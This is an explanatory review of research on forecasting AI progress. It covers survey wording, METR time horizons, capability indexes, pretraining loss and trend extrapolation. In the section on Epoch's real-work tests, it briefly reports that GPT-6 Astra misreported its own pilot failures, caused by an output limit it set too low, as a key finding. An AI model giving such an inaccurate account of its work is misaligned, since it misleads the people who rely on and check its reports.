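# Research Threads for Forecasting AI Development

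## What AI forecasts predict and where the research threads came from

AI forecasting is the study of how capable AI systems are likely to become, how soon, and with what effects on work and society. Forecasters use expert surveys, prediction markets, extrapolated trends and mathematical models. Companies, governments and safety researchers use the results to make plans. Much of the work is measuring what drives AI progress, because a forecast that gives only a date is hard to check until that date has passed.

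### How developers build a model

Nearly all the systems that forecasters now study use neural networks, which are large mathematical functions built from simple connected units. Numbers called weights set the strength of each connection. During training, an algorithm, rather than a person, sets the weights by measuring the network's errors on examples and adjusting the weights to reduce those errors.

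The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes AI development in stages. Developers first collect and clean data, then run pretraining, in which the network processes billions or trillions of examples of text, images or audio. A language model, for instance, learns to predict what comes next in a text. Pretraining takes weeks or months and uses tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. It produces a base model with broad knowledge but no specialised purpose. Developers then refine the base model, often by reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and the training process rewards good outputs and penalises bad ones. The reward can come from human ratings or, in mathematics and programming, from an automatic check of the answer.

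Until about 2025, most improvement came from pretraining larger models on more data with more computing power. During 2025, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, gains came increasingly from later training stages and from letting models do more computation to work through intermediate steps before answering. A trend line fitted to pretraining alone will therefore miss part of the improvement.

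"Compute" means computing resources. Forecasters measure it in FLOP, or floating-point operations, which are single steps of arithmetic such as one multiplication. (FLOP/s is a speed, the number of operations per second.) Training compute is the total number of operations used to train one model. The largest training runs probably passed 10^26 FLOP in 2025, according to Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards*. A chip performing 10^15 operations a second without pause would take about 3,000 years to do that many, and 100,000 such chips would take under two weeks.

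Researchers compare the finished models using benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule. Benchmark scores are easy to collect and plot over time, but they often overstate how useful a system will be in practice because real work is messier than a test.

### From inputs to effects on society

Forecasters usually treat AI progress as a causal chain. Compute, data and algorithms determine what a model can do (its capability). Capability makes it possible to automate work, and automation changes productivity, employment and security. Each step needs its own evidence, and a forecaster can be right about one and badly wrong about the next.

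*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a study from the research organisation RAND, divides the later part of the chain into when a capability first exists (probably inside the company that developed it), when it is deployed in widely used products, and when it begins to have measurable effects on society. The delays between these can be long. In American manufacturing, productivity gains across the sector came two to four decades after factories first adopted electricity. Software spreads faster, and ChatGPT reached 100 million users within two months. A computer scientist who predicts artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI with human-level ability across most kinds of work) by 2030 and an economist who expects no major effect on labour until 2045 could therefore both be right.

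Skill at predicting one part of AI development does not settle arguments about the other parts. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* reports that people who expected human-level AI by 2030 and people who expected it later had predicted the developments of 2025 about equally well.

### Dates, quantities and conditionals

The most familiar forecast gives a date for an event. In a careful example from Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), a panel surveyed in April and May 2026 forecast when more than half of its members would agree that AGI exists. AGI meant a commercially available system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The median expert gave an 80%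 chance of this agreement before 2100 and, if it does happen, a median year of 2050.

That "if" is easy to lose. Half of 80% is 40%, so these answers imply roughly a 40% chance by 2050, and the year in which the overall chance reaches 50% comes later. (The sum is rough, because each figure is a median over different people's answers.)

Other forecasts give a value for a quantity at a stated time. The same panel predicted the best model's time horizon at the end of 2026. A model's time horizon is the length of software task, measured in human working time, that it completes with 80% success. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, publishes the measurements. The longest horizon was 1.5 hours when the survey opened, and the median expert expected 3.4 hours by the end of December. Before the survey closed, METR had measured 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model.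 Forecasters can soon check the assumptions behind forecasts like this one, but such forecasts don't predict how a three-hour horizon would affect jobs.

A conditional forecast states what will follow if something else happens, such as how AI capability will change if training compute stops growing. A forecaster can answer this without predicting whether compute will stop growing, and a government considering limits on compute needs this kind of forecast.

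InvestmentNews' *Economists expect AI to lift growth, but not transform it* describes a March 2026 study in which Karger and colleagues asked economists to forecast the American labour force participation rate, the share of adults who have or seek a job. The rate was 62.6% in 2025. The median forecasts for 2050 were 59.2% if AI progress is slow, 57.0% if it is moderate and 55.0% if it is rapid. Within the rapid scenario, the range from the 10th to the 90th percentile ran from 45.5% to 61.0%. That range spans 15.5 percentage points, while the slow and rapid medians are only 4.2 points apart, so most of the uncertainty about the participation rate would remain even if these economists knew how fast AI would progress.

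### Defining the target

A predicted date means little until the forecaster says exactly what will happen then. The best-known demonstration is *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, for which Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues surveyed 2,778 AI researchers in October 2023 and asked about human-level AI in two ways.

Some respondents forecast "high-level machine intelligence", the point when unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Others forecast "full automation of labour", the point when machines could do the same for every occupation. Both questions excluded jobs in which being human is an advantage, such as serving on a jury, and respondents were asked to consider feasibility, not adoption. Each person gave three pairs of years and probabilities. Grace and colleagues fitted a curve to each set and averaged the curves.

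The averaged forecast reached 50% in 2047 for every task and in 2116 for every occupation.

This seems incoherent. An occupation is a bundle of tasks, so machines that can do every task better and more cheaply should also be able to do every occupation, or nearly every one. Yet the gap is 69 years, and the 2016 and 2022 editions of the survey also had gaps of more than 60 years. Grace and colleagues say they do not know the cause. The question about tasks told respondents to assume that science continues without major disruption, but the question about occupations did not. The occupation question, unlike the task question, also came after a series of specific jobs, including surgeon and truck driver, and thinking about real jobs may make automation seem harder. In a 2024 preprint of the paper, Grace, Stewart and colleagues also suggest that some respondents took the occupation question to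 be about adoption, despite being instructed otherwise.

That last explanation seems quite plausible, because specialists make the same mistake. Sarma and colleagues describe the full-automation estimate as covering economic deployment as well as capability, although the question excluded deployment.

Smaller changes in wording also affect the forecasts. Respondents who were given probabilities and asked for years put a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence 17 years away, while those given years and asked for probabilities put it 34 years away. Quoting 2047 as "when experts expect human-level AI" is therefore a mistake unless the definition and method are included. The estimate is also dated. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, finds that many people, including AI experts, underestimated progress in the 18 months to October 2026.

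### How the research agenda formed

Researchers have long complained about the targets of AI forecasts, and this complaint shaped the first attempt at a common research agenda, *Forecasting AI Progress* (Gruetzemacher, Dorner and colleagues, 2020). The paper contrasts predictions of general machine intelligence, which had mostly gone badly and had no metric for tracking progress, with predictions about chess, which had one. In 1995 Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig extended the trend in the best chess programs' ratings since 1965 and correctly predicted that a machine would pass the world champion's level in 1997.

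Gruetzemacher and colleagues used the Delphi method, which the RAND Corporation originally developed for forecasting, to decide what the field should work on. Experts answer a questionnaire separately, facilitators send back a summary of the answers, and the experts respond again after reading it. The facilitators invited 32 people with experience in economics, technology forecasting or AI forecasting, and 15 took part. In the first round, participants listed the questions and methods they thought researchers should prioritise. The facilitators merged duplicates, grouped the suggestions and circulated them for comment. In the second round, 12 of the 15 scored each suggestion from 1 to 5 for importance and for feasibility.

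Participants rated the question of how to validate forecasts of AI progress as most important (4.62), followed by how to make forecasts useful to decision-makers (4.54). They also rated the question of how well long-term forecasting can work as important (4.1), but gave it the lowest feasibility score (2.13). Among methods, they favoured hybrids of statistics and human judgement (4.52). Simple extrapolation scored well for both importance and feasibility, while forecasting tournaments scored below 3 for importance.

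Small differences between the scores mean little, because between seven and eleven people scored each question, some methods received only two scores, and practitioners seem to have been overrepresented. The exercise is more useful as a list of what people in a small field thought it was missing.

Matthew Barnett, a researcher at Epoch (now Epoch AI), offered a shorter list of three research threads in a 2023 talk at an effective altruism conference. Barnett had the impression that informed people kept changing their picture of what advanced AI would be. In 2013 many would have described a program that searches through possible actions for the best one, in 2018 a reinforcement learner in a rich simulated world, and in 2023 a scaled-up language model. Although this was only an impression, it supports the talk's main claim that researchers needed to work on basic assumptions before refining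 a date.

One question was whether software or hardware drives AI progress. If researchers find better algorithms mainly by thinking hard, intelligent AI systems could find still better ones, and progress might become self-reinforcing. If researchers mostly try things until something works, progress depends more on the supply of compute for experiments, and intelligent AI helps less. Barnett did not know which account was closer to the truth, and the surveyed researchers apparently did not either. Grace and colleagues asked them how much halving each of five inputs would have slowed AI progress over the previous decade. On average, they thought that halving the fall in computing costs would have slowed it most, and halving researcher effort or algorithmic progress least. But answers varied enormously, and so many people chose 0% or 100% that some had probably misunderstood the question.

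The next thread was transfer learning, or how much training on one kind of data improves performance on another. Barnett's example was robotics, where good data are scarce and expensive. If knowledge from internet video or simulation carries over to physical machines, capable robots could follow soon after capable language models. Otherwise, there could be first-rate AI mathematicians long before there is a robot that moves as reliably as a small child.

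The last was takeoff speed, which covers how quickly AI goes from one level of capability to a much higher one and whether society gets any warning.

Barnett compared AI forecasting to climate science, in which researchers model a system to understand and predict it. A commenter on the published transcript called the comparison dubious because climate scientists have a huge record of past climates and know a good deal about what drove the changes, whereas nobody has a record of past AGIs. On this view, the work is informed speculation, and "forecasting" is too strong a word for it. Barnett accepted that climate researchers have far more data and an easier problem, but held that the two activities are conceptually alike.

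The objection is strong against any model that outputs a year for AGI but much weaker against work on the individual links, because researchers can measure and extrapolate past trends in training compute, benchmark scores and algorithmic efficiency.

A forecaster combines those links by first multiplying training compute by the savings from better methods. The product is called effective compute. If a developer uses four times as much compute, and new algorithms cut the compute needed for a given result to a third, the new model should match one trained the old way on twelve times the original compute. The forecaster estimates capability from effective compute, while data and transfer determine which tasks that capability extends to. Capable AI systems then speed up algorithmic progress by helping with AI research, and the strength of this feedback largely determines takeoff speed. Barnett's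 question about thinking versus experimenting therefore matters both for explaining where past algorithmic gains came from and for predicting how much automated researchers could add to them.

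## Measuring AI capability on one scale

Estimating capability from effective compute, or plotting progress over several years, requires a measure that stays useful as models improve. Single benchmarks rarely last that long. Most models score near zero on a hard new benchmark, but within a few years, sometimes months, all the good models score near the top and the benchmark no longer distinguishes them. Forecasters call this saturation.

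*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) gives examples of one benchmark that is too hard to distinguish between two models and another that is too easy. OpenAI's early models GPT and GPT-2 would both score 0% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, although GPT-2 was substantially more capable. The much later o1 and o3 would probably both get nearly everything right on WinoGrande, an older test of common sense. A trend line through one benchmark's scores will therefore flatten once models can answer nearly all its questions, whether or not AI progress has slowed.

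Researchers have tried three ways to measure AI capability on one scale. METR measures the length of the tasks a model can complete, Epoch AI fits an index to many benchmarks at once, and OpenAI and Anthropic have recently published the losses of their pretrained models.

### Time horizon

The best-known scale comes from METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025). METR first defined a model's time horizon at 50% success. The Forecasting Research Institute's panel forecast the horizon at a stricter 80%. METR chose task length because AI agents seemed to struggle more with stringing many actions together than with the skill or knowledge needed for any single step. Human working time also predicted model success well.

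AXRP's *David Rein on METR Time Horizons* (2026) gives the example of a 50% horizon of 4 hours and 50 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5, an Anthropic model. This means the model succeeds about half the time at software tasks that take a skilled person nearly five hours. People often misread the number. It does not measure how long the model itself can run, and METR ignores how long the model takes.

*On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) describes the procedure behind METR's plot. METR has 228 software tasks, ranging from looking up a fact to training a classifier, each with written instructions and a program that scores the result. Software engineers typically make about four timed attempts at each task in total. METR takes the geometric mean of the successful times, which gives a very slow attempt less weight than an ordinary average would. For 29% of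 the tasks, METR could not get a valid measurement, often because too few people succeeded, so it used an expert's estimate of the human time instead. METR then runs each AI model on the same tasks, several times per task and without human help.

The next step is to fit a curve for each model:

ln( p / (1 − p) ) = α − β × log₂(t)

Here t is the time a human takes to complete a task, and p is the model's probability of success on tasks of that length. The left side is the natural logarithm of the odds of success, or log-odds. A higher α means a stronger model, and each doubling of task length lowers the log-odds by β. The fitting procedure finds the values of α and β that best match the observed successes and failures, giving less weight to large groups of similar tasks.

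At the 50% horizon, the odds are 1 to 1 and their natural logarithm is zero, so log₂(t) = α/β. At the 80% horizon, the odds are 4 to 1 and their natural logarithm is about 1.39, so log₂(t) = (α − 1.39)/β.

Suppose the fit for a hypothetical model gives α = 4.2 and β = 0.6, with time in minutes. Its 50% horizon is 2^7, or 128 minutes, and its 80% horizon is 2^4.7, or about 26 minutes. The same curve gives it a 92% chance of completing an 8-minute task and a 23% chance of completing one that takes eight and a half hours. So a model with a "two-hour horizon" still fails about one in five 26-minute tasks, and it sometimes completes a task that takes a full working day.

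A METR researcher later tried giving every model the same β, and Nguyen and Fithian confirm that this version predicts held-out results better than the original. If all models share the same β, the 80% horizon is a fixed fraction of the 50% horizon (about a fifth in the example above), so quoting both horizons instead of one adds no information about which model is better or by how much.

### Capability indexes

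The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) uses the framework that Ho and colleagues developed at Epoch AI and Google DeepMind. They give every model a capability C, every benchmark a difficulty D, and every benchmark a slope a, which describes how sharply scores rise as models improve. The predicted score is

score = σ( a × (C − D) )

where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^−x), an S-shaped curve that runs from 0 to 1. A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. If its capability is far above the difficulty, the score barely moves with further improvement, which is saturation in algebraic form.

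Ho and colleagues fitted this equation to 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. More than four-fifths of the 6,802 possible scores were missing, but the method still works because different models were tested on overlapping sets of benchmarks. If an old model was tested on an easy benchmark and a medium one, and a new model on the medium benchmark and a hard one, their scores on the medium benchmark link the easy one to the hard one. To keep enough of these links, the researchers dropped models with scores on three or fewer benchmarks.

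The scale has no natural zero or unit. Adding the same amount to every C and D leaves all the predicted scores unchanged, and so does doubling every C and D while halving every slope. Ho and colleagues therefore fixed WinoGrande's difficulty at 0 and its slope at 1. This put GPT-4's capability at 1.60, o3's at 2.51 and GPT-5's at 2.65. With these values, the equation predicts WinoGrande scores of 83%, 92% and 93%. It is difficult to tell o3 and GPT-5 apart on WinoGrande, but harder benchmarks separate them.

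Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index* applies the same approach to newer data and uses a scale that is easier to read. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150. Anthropic keeps its own version, the AECI, on which Claude 3.5 Sonnet also scores 130. EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026) reports that METR used the AECI to study the pace of progress inside Anthropic.

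The ECI and the time horizon both come from item response theory, the statistics that exam designers use to estimate the ability of pupils and the difficulty of questions together. METR measures a task's difficulty by how long it takes people, while Ho and colleagues infer a benchmark's difficulty from how well various models do on it.

An index that doesn't require timing tasks is inexpensive to build and can include any subject with published scores. But a score of 150 is not meaningful by itself. It does not represent 15% more capability than a score of 130, because the zero point is arbitrary.

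Ho and colleagues suggest two ways to give the numbers some meaning. One is to count in familiar jumps: o1-mini is about half a "GPT-4-to-GPT-5 jump" above GPT-4. That's vivid for people who have used those models, but nobody can say what tasks a system two jumps beyond today's best would manage. The other is to convert the index into a time horizon. For models with both measurements they fitted

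time horizon in minutes = exp( 3.69 × C − 4.58 )

This gives just under 4 minutes for GPT-4, close to the 4 minutes Nguyen and Fithian quote, and about three hours for GPT-5. The correlation was strong (R² = 0.85, compared with a median of 0.62 for single benchmarks). So, at least up to late 2025, models ranked in mostly the same order on both scales.

A single number also hides specialisation. In Ho and colleagues' data, Claude models did better than predicted on a coding benchmark and worse on one that mixes images and text, while Google's Gemini models tended to do the opposite. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* splits the index by subject. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 166 overall, against 164 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1. It scored a record 170 on mathematics but trailed Fable 5.1 on software engineering, 164 to 167. Someone forecasting the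 automation of programming would therefore rank Fable 5.1 above Astra, even though Astra leads the overall index.

Gaps of two points deserve little weight. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, give Fable 5.1 a score of 166, not 164, probably because Epoch updates the index continuously, so a model's score can change even when the model hasn't. Scores at the top are also less certain than scores in the middle because they depend on the newest benchmarks. Few models do well on these benchmarks, and Ho and colleagues think their method somewhat overestimates the benchmarks' difficulty.

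### Pretraining loss

Neither scale existed before 2025, but developers have tracked pretraining loss for much longer. *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (Raschka, 2026) explains the calculation with the sentence "I really like chocolate". Given the first three words, the model assigns a probability to "chocolate" as the next token (a word or piece of a word). The loss for that token is the negative natural logarithm of the probability, which is 0.69 for a probability of 50% and 3.0 for 5%. The average over every token in a text is the model's loss on that text, also called log-perplexity. Developers compute it on text held out of the training data.

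In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist published the company's loss curve in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) and proposed loss as a shared measure for the industry. Pachocki argues that most techniques in modern AI harness an intelligence that comes from one simpler process, training a predictor on a huge body of data. If so, the quality of the predictor is the thing to track.

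The curve covers 13 models since GPT-3.5. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) notes that OpenAI measured all of them on held-out data from its own codebase. GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99, GPT-4 had about 0.91, and a model at about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics. Those losses correspond to typical probabilities (again a geometric mean) of 37%, 40% and 47% for the correct next token, so the step from GPT-4 to new mathematics came with a rise of seven percentage points. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reproduces a remark by Eliezer Yudkowsky, a long-standing writer on AI risk, that nobody on Earth had predicted which capabilities would appear at which point on this scale. A forecaster who knew next year's loss exactly would still have to guess what the model could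 do.

Two weeks later, Kaplan (2026) responded by publishing Anthropic's curve in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, calls loss an excellent research tool, useful for example in predicting a model's strength after pretraining, but lists three drawbacks to using it as a limit on development.

The most important drawback for forecasters is that loss leaves out everything a model gains from reinforcement learning. Kaplan compares OpenAI's losses with AECI scores:

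| Model | Pretraining loss (approx.) | AECI |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4.5 clearly has the best loss of these models but scores 12 points below o3 on the index. GPT-4.5 was a larger pretrained model, whereas o1 and o3 had extensive reinforcement learning that taught them to reason through problems before answering. An index that Ho and colleagues fitted a year earlier also puts GPT-4.5 (2.09) well below o3 (2.51), so the reversal is not specific to Anthropic's version. Loss and the index also diverged among Anthropic's own models. Three successive Claude Sonnet models, 3.5 to 3.7, had nearly equal losses, but their AECI scores rose from 130 to 133 and then to 140.

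Better pretraining does have some effect. Between GPT-4o and GPT-4.5, the loss fell by 0.028 and the index rose by 10 points. But a forecaster who tracked only OpenAI's loss would have missed most of what happened from 2023 to late 2025. Mowshowitz points out that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 differ little on the curve, although they are almost three years apart.

*At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve* (Ivanov) estimates how much capability improves when loss does not. Among open-weight reasoning models, ECI scores at a fixed loss rose 52% as fast as the best scores overall (95% confidence interval 35% to 75%), and the kind of text used to measure loss barely affected the result. Ivanov is unsure whether this holds for the leading closed models. If it does, roughly half of recent progress would continue even if loss stopped improving.

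Kaplan's next objection is that developers can shift the number, even unintentionally, by changing the training set-up or the format of the evaluation. Suppose a model's total surprise over a file is 900, spread over 1,000 tokens, which gives a loss of 0.90. If the developer switches to a tokeniser that cuts the same file into 900 longer tokens, equally good predictions give a loss of 1.00. Mowshowitz relays a concern that OpenAI's curve may not correct for such a switch between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. An uncorrected switch to longer tokens would make the later models look worse than they are. Averaging over characters instead of tokens would fix this problem but not others. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) describes a model that never outputs the letter Z. Such a model could be extremely capable, but its loss on ordinary text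 would be infinite.

The remaining drawback concerns policy: a cap on loss would push developers towards more reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks could be more dangerous.

Each company measures loss on its own code, so readers can compare the slopes of Anthropic's and OpenAI's curves but not their levels. Loss is probably best used to compare successive pretrained models from one developer, with the same test data and tokenizer. The other two scales are poorly suited to this narrow purpose because they score finished systems, which mixes the effect of pretraining with the effects of everything that came after.

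### Whether equal steps are equal gains

Forecasters want to say that progress has sped up, or that one model was a bigger leap than another. Both claims compare distances on a scale, so they assume that steps of equal size represent equal gains anywhere on it. *General capability* (Lewis, 2026) argues that no measure of AI capability has this property. One more point on a benchmark may represent a tiny improvement or a huge one, whereas a rise of one degree Celsius is the same increase in temperature wherever it starts.

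Nguyen and Fithian tested METR's assumption that difficulty for AI rises in a straight line with the logarithm of human time, so that going from 3 minutes to 30 is the same increase in difficulty as going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. They replaced the straight line with a curve, shared by 26 AI models, that can take any shape as long as difficulty never falls as tasks get longer. In their fuller version, each task also has its own difficulty, which can lie above or below the curve, because two half-hour tasks may not be equally hard.

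The curve was close to straight over most of the range but nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes. Tasks that take people half an hour were hardly more difficult for AI than tasks that take a few minutes. The jump from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than the jump from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold. A rise from 4 minutes to 15 may reflect only a small improvement. The new curves predicted held-out results better than METR's, which is a good reason to take the flat stretch seriously.

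A flat success curve also makes a model's 50% horizon hard to estimate. If the model is almost as likely to succeed at 20-minute tasks as at 3-minute ones, a few lucky runs can greatly shift the point where its curve crosses 50%. Horizons for models of GPT-4's generation fall in this range, so the early points on METR's plot are less reliable than their neat placement suggests.

Nguyen and Fithian found that the time a task takes humans tracks its difficulty for AI well overall, and they do not dispute that horizons have grown exponentially. The fitting does not use release dates, so the method could not have produced the growth by itself. But their result means we can't assume that each doubling of the horizon is the same amount of progress.

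The ECI has no such flat stretch because it doesn't use human time, but the gaps between its scores depend on the S-shaped curve that Ho and colleagues chose for simplicity. A different S-shaped curve would probably change those gaps and leave the models in much the same order. Lewis's objection therefore applies to the ECI too, and the safest use of any of these scales is to rank models.

### When the test runs out of hard tasks

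METR's original plot ended with Claude Mythos in May 2026. That November, METR's *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026) reported that the abilities most relevant to AI research were also getting harder to measure.

To locate a model's 50% horizon on the fitted curve, METR needs tasks that the model fails about half the time. Suppose the longest tasks take people 16 hours and a model succeeds at 77% of them. Its horizon is then longer than 16 hours, but the estimate depends on how steeply the success rate falls on longer tasks, for which there is no data. Three curves that pass through the same 77% give horizons of 45 hours with a slope of 0.8, 64 hours with a slope of 0.6, and 128 hours with a slope of 0.4.

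Adding longer tasks would solve this, but someone has to time people doing them. At four attempts each, fifty tasks of 100 hours would take 20,000 hours of skilled work, or about ten years of full-time work for one engineer. METR's November update adds tasks far longer than the original ones, with estimated human times, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Estimates extend the scale to longer tasks, but they weaken its main advantage, which was that METR had measured how long people took.

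The update also includes an index, the MCI, which METR fits with a method separate from the time horizon. In principle, an index doesn't need human timings, because the pattern of successes and failures across models shows which tasks are hard. But it still needs tasks that the best models sometimes fail.

### From test scores to messy work

METR's 228 tasks all have an automatic scorer, and so do most of the benchmarks behind the ECI. Automatic scoring also makes a task suitable for reinforcement learning. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) warns that such measures rely heavily on programming and mathematics, where developers have concentrated their training, and that AI performance on harder-to-check work may not be improving as fast. If so, a capability scale built from checkable tasks will rise faster than AI's general usefulness.

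METR's update tested models on some work that is harder to check. Newsroom America reports that models had to design new AI evaluations, and METR's researchers considered none of these evaluations useful. Models also scored philosophical arguments less well than people did.

In October 2026, Epoch AI ran a broader test on its own staff's work, giving six models 11 realistic tasks, including designing graphics, planning research projects and drafting short articles. Graders held the outputs to the same requirements as an employee's work. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the leading models, Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the requirements on average. Every output would have been rejected or sent back for revision if a person had submitted it.

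The details are more informative than the average. Models did better at well-defined coding and data analysis than at tasks that needed judgement. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the limit on output length so low that 22% of the runs returned no answer, then presented those failures as a key finding about the models under study. A person could easily make the same mistake with the limit. An automatic scorer for the code would probably not catch the second mistake, which was reporting the failures as a finding.

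Epoch repeated the exercise in November with newer models. Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none of the six met the employee standard, not even the two at the top of the ECI. Epoch is one small research organisation, and models may do better or worse at other kinds of work, but a model can lead the index and still fall short of what an employer expects.

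Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares 80% time horizons estimated from models' ECI scores with the horizons that OpenAI and Google report for their own internal work. The estimates were 33 times OpenAI's figure and 41 times Google's, a large gap between benchmarks and real work. Some of this gap may come from converting index scores into horizons, and some from differences in what counts as a task or a success. But a factor of 33 is too large to dismiss on those grounds alone, and the result is in the same direction as that of Epoch's test.

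Epoch's scores do not translate directly into progress towards automation. Hong and colleagues warn that meeting 65% of the requirements does not mean being 65% of the way to automating the job, because the models may have met the easier requirements first. A task also does not become worth handing over in proportion to its score, because a person still has to find and fix the errors in an almost acceptable report. Epoch removed one task, making basic charts, from the test because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart at the first attempt. Epoch's staff now partly automate that step in their daily work.

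## Extrapolating capability trends

Forecasters mostly use capability scales for trend extrapolation, which means fitting a curve to past results and extending it into the future. They have to choose which quantity to track, which years to fit and what shape of curve to use.

The estimated doubling time of AI capabilities can differ by a factor of two depending on which tasks are used to measure them. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025), the full paper behind METR's time horizon, found that the horizons of models from 2024 doubled every 143 days on METR's tasks, but about every 70 days on SWE-bench Verified, a popular set of programming problems. Part of that gap is probably an artefact, because the people who estimated how long the SWE-bench problems take seem to have underestimated the time needed for the easy ones. This makes weak early models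 look weaker and the growth look steeper.

### Fitting the line

A quantity that doubles at regular intervals curves upwards on an ordinary graph, but its logarithm rises in a straight line. So the forecaster takes the models that beat every earlier release, takes the logarithm of each one's time horizon h, and finds the straight line that best fits those values against the release date t:

log₂(h) = a + t/d

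Here d is the doubling time, and a sets the height of the line. The forecaster extends the line to some threshold and reads off the date. Kwa and colleagues used a threshold of 167 hours, about a month of full-time work.

To estimate the uncertainty in the doubling time, they resampled task families, tasks and runs with replacement and refitted everything 10,000 times. The middle 95% of the doubling times ran from 166 to 240 days, with a central estimate of 207 days, or about seven months. That range is narrow compared with the error bars on a single model's horizon, which have historically been about a factor of two in each direction (METR, 2026). The slope is more certain than the individual horizons because unusually easy tasks raise every model's horizon together, which shifts the line up without changing its slope.

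The interval accounts for random variation in the choice of tasks, but not for the possibility that the trend will change. Kwa and colleagues attribute most of their uncertainty to that possibility and to the difference between their tasks and real work.

Small differences in the doubling time add up quickly. Suppose two forecasters agree that the best model has a two-hour horizon today, but one expects it to double every seven months and the other every four:

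| Months from now | Doubling every 7 months | Doubling every 4 months |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 hours | 2 hours |
| 6 | 3.6 hours | 5.7 hours |
| 12 | 6.6 hours | 16 hours |
| 18 | 12 hours | 45 hours |
| 24 | 22 hours | 128 hours |

After two years, one forecaster expects AI to manage tasks of nearly three working days and the other expects more than three working weeks.

Errors in the starting point matter much less than errors in the doubling time. Kwa and colleagues give the example of OpenAI's o1, which had a horizon of 39 minutes and so needed eight doublings to reach a month. At 218 days each, that takes 4.8 years. If o1's true horizon were half as long, the date would be 0.6 years later, but if the doubling time were twice as long, it would be 4.8 years later. Much of the criticism of METR's plot concerns the height of the points, which affects the date less than the slope does.

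### The faster trend since 2024

In the 2025 paper, the 50% horizon grew from 2 seconds for GPT-2 in 2019 to 110 minutes for o3 in 2025, nearly twelve doublings. But o3 was further above the long-term trend line than chance would easily explain (p = 0.006), and the trend fitted only to 2024 and 2025 models was clearly steeper. Extrapolating the long-term trend gave a one-month horizon around mid-2029, while the recent trend gave 2027, or even late 2026.

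Forecasters in early 2025 had to decide, based on seven models, whether the faster trend would last. It had a plausible cause, since developers had begun using reinforcement learning to train models to carry out long sequences of actions. Developers might keep finding gains of this kind, or they might have found the easiest ones first, in which case growth would slow again. Kwa and colleagues leaned towards faster growth but kept the long-term trend as their main estimate, which seems reasonable given so few data points.

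METR published new estimates in January 2026, after adding tasks and correcting some old ones. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) gives these doubling times in days:

| Models included | Original 170 tasks | Revised 228 tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 | 196 |
| Since 2023 | 165 | 131 |
| Since 2024 | 109 | 89 |

The revised figure since 2019 reuses the old estimates for models released before 2023. Growth is faster in later windows with either set of tasks. The revision also cut the doubling time since 2023 by about a fifth, mostly because the estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57% while the estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55%. METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different mix of difficulty. The 95% interval for the 131-day figure is 107 to 161 days. Malo, Yu and Qiu (2026), in *The Customer Is the Builder*, got 129 days for the same period from public data.

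The faster trend lasted at least until the spring of 2026. On the revised tasks, o3 had a horizon of 121 minutes in April 2025. A seven-month doubling time implies 6.6 hours a year later, and a four-month doubling time implies 16 hours. According to the website Globaia, METR's figure for April 2026 was roughly 17 hours. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* marks anything above 16 hours as unreliable, but even half of 17 hours would exceed the slower trend's 6.6 hours. That 6.6-hour projection is also high for the slower trend, because it starts from o3, which was already above the old trend line.

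As this evidence came in, Kokotajlo and Lifland of the AI Futures Project cut their estimates of the current doubling time from 5.5 months to 4 and 4.5 months respectively (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*). Partly as a result, their median dates for an AI that a developer would rather keep than its entire staff of human software engineers moved from late 2029 to mid-2028 (Kokotajlo) and from early 2032 to mid-2030 (Lifland). After being impressed by Claude Opus 4.6, Kokotajlo also lowered his estimate of the 80% horizon that such a system would need from three years to one.

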